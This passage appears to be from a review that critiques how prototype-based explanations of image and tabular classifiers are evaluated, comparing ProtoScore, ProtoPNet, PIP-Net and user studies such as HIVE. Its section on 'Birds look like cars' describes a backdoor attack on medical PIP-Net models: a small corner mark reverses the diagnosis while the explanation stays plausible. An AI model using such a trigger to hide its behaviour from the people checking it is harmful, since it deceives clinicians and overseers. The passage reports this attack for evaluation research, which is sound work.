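Labels could also come from a measure of how typical each instance is. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, used five independent methods to score the instances of four image datasets by how well the rest of the data represents them. The five scores were highly correlated, which suggests that evaluators can measure typicality without relying on one particular clustering. They could report it for each prototype.

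### Separate criteria instead of exclusion

ProtoScore in its current form is a poor test of boundary prototypes, because several of the scores in its total penalise distance from the centre of a class. A method that deliberately places its prototypes near the boundary would get a low total, which would be little evidence of whether it had succeeded. Leaving such methods out is fairer than ranking them last. This reason concerns what the scores can measure, and Monke and colleagues give a different one.

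Letting users weight the properties by their own priorities, as Monke and colleagues suggest for future versions, wouldn't solve the problem. No score increases when a prototype shows where the classifier's answer changes. On the six-point line, the central pair would still score higher even if Confidence and Input Completeness had zero weight, because it also has higher Contrastivity and Covariate Complexity.

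Methods for finding semi-factuals show one way to add an example near the decision boundary. Aryal and Keane compared five of these methods on seven datasets, separately measuring how far an example is from the query, how close it is to the other class and how well it fits the distribution of its own class. The rankings differed between measures. One method found the examples farthest from the query but ranked fourth for fitting the class, probably because it selected outliers. Cummins and Bridge's methods found the examples closest to the other class.

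Poché and colleagues propose measuring an example's closeness to the boundary by its distance to the nearest instance of another class. This distance is 3 for the prototypes at −2 and 2, and 2 for those at −1 and 1, so the edge pair scores better on this measure. An evaluator could apply it to prototypes that a method presents as borderline, and keep R₂ or Input Completeness for those it presents as typical. For ST-ProtoPNet, the evaluator would score the support and trivial prototypes separately, each for their own purpose, and the whole set for coverage.

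The new measure would need its own safeguard against outliers. Suppose someone has wrongly labelled an instance at −1.5 as class B. Its nearest instances of class A are only 0.5 away, so as a prototype of class B it would score better than every correctly labelled instance. The classifier assigns −1.5 to class A, so an evaluator could catch this error by accepting only prototypes that the classifier assigns to the class they are supposed to illustrate. But an outlier at 0.1 caused by a faulty measurement would pass this check, and only someone who knows the data could tell that it doesn't belong there.

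## Whether representative prototypes explain the classifier

Prototypes can represent a dataset well without representing the classifier that learned from it. For example, in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) rendered images of three-dimensional shapes in three classes, each with two shapes of its own, such as a cube and a sphere for one class and a cylinder and a cone for another. They expected ProtoPNet to learn one prototype for each shape, but the two prototypes of each class were very similar.

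Sinhamahapatra and colleagues count the two similar prototypes as redundant, and they would be redundant in a summary of the class. But they also note that training did not push the network to learn the second shape, because one shape is enough to identify the class. If the network uses only one shape, two similar prototypes describe it accurately. A set with one prototype for each shape would cover the data better, but it would then wrongly suggest that the network uses both.

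### Prototypes that fit any classifier

Most methods select prototypes without using a model, according to Poché and colleagues. Prototypes selected this way are the same for every classifier trained on the data, so they can't explain why one classifier works and another fails. Running a classifier on the prototypes adds information, but not always enough to explain its behavior.

Suppose a dataset contains 50 identical red circles in class A and 50 identical blue squares in class B. One red circle and one blue square satisfy both assumptions as prototypes, since they are real instances and together represent the whole dataset. One classifier could sort these images by colour and another by shape. Both would classify every image correctly, so neither the prototypes nor their fidelity would show which feature a classifier uses. A red square would distinguish them, because the colour classifier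 would put it in class A and the shape classifier in class B. But the dataset contains no red square, and neither assumption would lead a method to show one.

### Explaining a model that fits badly

Monke and colleagues measure Correctness by fidelity because they distinguish the model from the data. Comparing the prototypes with known true ones would penalise an accurate explanation of a badly trained model.

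For example, the sensor signals in SAWSINE come from four basic shapes but belong to only two classes. If a classifier relies on a shortcut and uses only the end of each signal, two prototypes might explain it fully. This explanation would score poorly when compared with the four true shapes, although the flaw is in the classifier.

The argument is sound, but it applies equally to the coverage assumption. Input Completeness also compares the explanation with the dataset, and it counts as much as Correctness in ProtoScore's total. If a poor match with the data doesn't make an explanation incorrect, requiring prototypes to represent the entire dataset needs a different justification. For instance, such prototypes could help users understand the data or notice what the model has missed.

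A possible compromise is to require prototypes that represent the data as the model encodes them. ProtoScore partly does this by looking for clusters in the latent space. If an encoder puts two kinds of heartbeat in the same place, one prototype can cover both, which is appropriate for a model that can't distinguish them.

This works only if distance in the latent space reflects what the classifier uses. An encoder that also serves a decoder has to keep details that the classifier may ignore. Suppose each latent vector has two coordinates. The classifier looks only at the first and chooses the class by its sign, while the second stores brightness for the decoder. The dataset has 25 instances at each of the points (1, 5), (1, −5), (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). With two real instances as prototypes and a perfect decoder, the scores are:

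| Prototypes | R₂ (lower is better) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) and (1, −5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 5) and (−1, −5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 5) and (−1, 5) | 50 | 1 |

The pairs with the best coverage of the data match the classifier's answer for only half of the instances, because the nearest prototype shares an instance's brightness but not necessarily its class. The pair with the worst coverage matches the classifier's answer for every instance. If the prototypes could lie anywhere, the pair with the best coverage would be (0, 5) and (0, −5), which are both exactly on the decision boundary. Four prototypes would remove the conflict between covering the data and matching the classifier, but would make the explanation longer.

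ProtoScore separates the true classes before clustering, so it would find four clusters here. With a little scatter around each point, all three pairs would get an Input Completeness of 0.5, so the score wouldn't distinguish the accurate explanation from the misleading ones. KMEx avoids this problem because it classifies every input solely by the class of the nearest centroid. Another solution is to use the model's output when selecting prototypes. Poché and colleagues describe M-PEER, which does this for models that predict numbers. It also uses the training data, and fidelity is one of its aims.

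### Three part-prototype models compared

In part-prototype models, the prototypes help compute the answer, so they represent the model in at least that sense. A user may still be unable to follow the computation. Schlinge and colleagues examined this by applying their 22 metrics to three models. ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to one class, while ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. PIP-Net uses each output channel of its encoder as a prototype, so it has no separate prototype vectors. Its training makes the channels respond similarly to two altered versions of the same image patch.

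All three models used the same type of encoder and the same 7-by-7 grid of patches. The results are averages over four training runs. The datasets were the usual bird and car benchmarks, NICO (animals, with different backgrounds in training and test images), and AWA2, where the network predicts an animal's visible attributes.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, birds | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
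| Accuracy, cars | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy, NICO | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy, AWA2 | 43.9% | 46.3% | 62.4% |
| Prototypes in use, birds | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Prototypes that respond to one bird photograph | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |

A prototype counts as responding if its similarity score is more than a tenth of the highest score for that photograph. No user could look at 1,348 prototypes, but most have no influence on a given class. In ProtoPNet's bird network, 99.3% of the final weights were practically zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per class, of which roughly 11 count for the class and 3 against it. PIP-Net also has about 14 per class, all of which count in favour. A complete explanation of one class score would therefore need about 14 prototypes in either network. Schlinge and colleagues evaluate the five most active prototypes, because users normally see only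 a few.

Schlinge and colleagues also tried ProtoPNet's pruning step, which is meant to delete background prototypes. It removed about 108 prototypes and lowered accuracy on birds from 70.2% to 69.1%. They infer that prototypes without a clear link to one class still matter to the result. This is plausible, but the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, and accuracy on NICO rose slightly.

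Their most important finding for users is that a prototype often shows one recognisable thing in a single photograph but several different things across the test set. The example pictures support this, since the matched patch in a test image and the nearest training patch often seem to show different things. Their consistency score is weaker evidence because the formula, as printed, averages over the annotated parts of the bird. If it includes all 15 parts, a prototype that shows only the head in every photograph would score just 1/15.

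PIP-Net did best overall, although it has no prototype vectors that could lie close to an instance. But none of the 22 metrics measures whether the prototypes resemble instances or cover the dataset, so the ranking is not evidence for or against either assumption. The models were also less accurate than in their original papers, with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool 5 to 10 points lower on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in their training setup, including a coarser grid for PIP-Net.

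### Covering one bird or all the birds

Two newer scores have names that suggest the coverage assumption. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, noticed that several prototypes of a species often point to the same part of the bird. Their Distinctiveness Score draws a box of fixed size around each prototype's best match in an image and averages the overlap between the boxes:

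Distinctiveness = 1 − average overlap between pairs of boxes

The Comprehensiveness Score joins the areas where each prototype responds strongly and measures their overlap with the outline of the bird. In both scores, overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area.

Zhu and colleagues' own model clusters the image patches of each species, leaving out the background, and uses the cluster means as prototypes. On bird photographs, with five prototypes per species and a strong pretrained encoder (DINOv2), it did better than earlier models:

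| Model | Accuracy | Distinctiveness | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88.2% | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| TesNet | 90.4% | 81.9% | 43.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 90.8% | 94.5% | 73.6% |

The comprehensiveness figures use the lowest of three thresholds for a strong response. At the highest threshold, they fall to 0.8%, 10.6% and 32.1%, but their order stays the same.

These scores measure how well prototypes cover the parts of one bird, not the whole dataset. The comprehensiveness formula rescales each prototype's responses before marking the areas, so the strongest response in the image is always 1. A bird with rare plumage that matches no prototype well can therefore score as high as a typical bird, and the average wouldn't reveal that the prototypes leave out a whole group.

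High scores don't guarantee a good account of the classifier either. If a network recognises a species by its beak alone, accurate prototypes would show only beaks and get low scores. A poor model can also score highly on distinctiveness. When Zhu and colleagues stopped removing background patches, distinctiveness was still 92.7%, but accuracy fell to 64.3%, and prototypes matched the same part of the bird across images far less often. They introduced the second score partly because prototypes scattered over the background can be distinct without being meaningful.

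### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, broke the resemblance assumption on purpose. They worked with ProtoViT, a relative of ProtoPNet in which each prototype consists of up to four image patches and similarity scores go up to 4. After training it on birds, they replaced every prototype with the most similar patches they could find in a collection of car photographs, and then fine-tuned the network. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that the training data didn't include. These are the average accuracies on bird photographs over five runs:

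| Encoder | Original prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, the network lost only 1.5 points of accuracy when it compared birds with cars. Cars also worked about as well as unfamiliar birds, except with the smallest encoder. Accuracy therefore can't show whether prototypes resemble the data. A distance check in the latent space might not detect the substitution either, because the procedure picks the car patches closest to the original bird prototypes.

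In one explanation, the network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that many different pictures can represent nearly the same vector, so a user can't tell from the displayed picture what the vector encodes. This is also true of real bird patches, but a user is less likely to notice the problem when a wing seems to match a wing.

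The car pictures may even be informative. One prototype matched black wings with black car doors, and another matched orange patches on birds with those on cars, which suggests that these prototypes respond to colour. A picture of another black wing would not have revealed this. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such readings are guesses, and that people tend to see the similarity they expect.

Their second attack leaves the prototypes looking sensible. They fine-tuned PIP-Net models for skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small mark in a corner of the image reverses the diagnosis, while the explanation stays close to the original. With the most successful encoder on skin lesions, accuracy on images without the mark went from 87.6% to 87.5%, and the mark reversed the diagnosis in 91.0% of cases. In another version, the mark also changed the explanation so that it seemed to justify the new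 diagnosis.

PIP-Net calculates its answer entirely from its prototype scores, so an attack that changes the answer must also change some scores. The complete calculation would show these changes, but a user who sees only a few highlighted patches could easily miss them. This is a reason to doubt Monke and colleagues' view that completeness holds by design in such models, at least for the explanation that users see.

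Both attacks require access to the model, so they show that misleading prototypes are possible, but not how often honest designers produce them. Baniecki and Biecek also found a failure that needed no attack. PIP-Net should be able to detect inputs unlike its training data, but the medical models classified about 65% of bird photographs as similar to theirs.

### What people learn from prototypes

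*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier's answers. Kim and colleagues, who are not the group behind MMD-critic, ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw an answer with its explanation and said whether they believed the answer. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was right. The researchers used bird species and hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

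They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM and BagNet, which show heatmaps of important image regions. The last column covers only images that the model classified correctly:

| Method | Believed correct answers | Believed wrong answers | Chose the right answer out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
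| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Guessing would give 25% in the last column, so ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information. They also produced the widest gap between belief in correct and in wrong answers, but participants still believed more than half of the wrong answers. The methods can be compared only approximately, because Kim and colleagues had to simplify the explanations to make the tasks manageable. For instance, ProtoTree participants worked through only the last two decisions in the tree.

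Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching image region. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost unrelated to the model's scores (correlation 0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies. They seem to have expected agreement to produce negative values, since they cite the lack of a significant negative correlation as evidence of a gap between people and the model. The p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are consistent with correlations calculated from only about ten ranks, which is too few to rule out moderate agreement.

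*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this design because people differ widely when they put numbers on vague concepts such as similarity, and because HIVE, unlike many of the models it evaluates, sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values. The first objection mainly affects the ratings, since the four-way choice has a correct answer. Hiding the activation values may have made that choice harder as well.

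HIVE evaluates prototype explanations in general, so its results can't show whether realistic prototypes or better coverage help. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both take their prototypes from real training patches, and no group of participants saw unrealistic prototypes or a set with worse coverage. In the same study, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between three automatic measures of GradCAM's heatmaps and participants' confidence in the answers. This gives some reason to doubt Monke and colleagues' expectation that automatic metrics may one day replace qualitative assessments by people.

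Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked 15 people to play "Guess who?" with prototypes from ten everyday classes, such as airliners, ambulances and grand pianos. Players saw the prototypes and chose the class from a list. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's. But when players judged the prototypes one at a time, only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's received the top score for usefulness in identifying the class.

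The game tests whether prototypes represent a class to people. A few random crops from photographs of ambulances would probably score well too, without any classifier. ProtoTree's low score doesn't mean its explanations are inaccurate, because its prototypes mark decisions on the way to an answer and many don't belong to the final class. The game comes closer to testing the coverage assumption than HIVE does, but a player can recognise an ambulance without seeing the variety of ambulances in the data. A separate question about redundancy might have measured that variety, but players often marked irrelevant prototypes as "not redundant".

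These studies all used part-prototypes. *This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025) works with tabular data and uses whole instances as prototypes. It highlights the features that matter most to the classifier in both the instance and its prototype, and calls these shared features "alike parts". The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the method measures the distance between two instances by how the trees treat them. The prototypes are therefore real instances, chosen using distances that come from the model itself.

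Karolczak and Stefanowski also add feature importance to the selection of prototypes, by minimising

Σ_i min_j [d(x_i, p_j) + β s(x_i, p_j)]

Here d is the distance between an instance and a prototype, s is large when the same features are important for both, and β sets the weight of s. In one case from a diabetes dataset, the original method highlighted only glucose. The new method selected a different prototype and also highlighted age and a measure of family history, which fits medical knowledge. As printed, however, the formula minimises s, so it favours prototypes whose important features differ from those of the instance. In the ablation study, the similarity tended to rise with β, so the sign may be a misprint.

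Karolczak and Stefanowski evaluated each set of prototypes by giving every test instance the class of its nearest prototype. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose from 42.7% with the original method to 62.3% with the new version for one selection algorithm, and from 73.9% to 76.6% for another. The new version had a built-in advantage, because they chose β and the other settings for the highest accuracy, and β = 0 gives the original method. Agreement with the forest's predictions would also be a better measure of the explanation than accuracy is.

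Every version of the method uses real instances, so the experiments don't test whether prototypes must resemble data instances. The accuracy figures are only indirect evidence of coverage. According to the abstract, the approach improves user comprehension, but the experiments measured accuracy and feature importance and had no participants.
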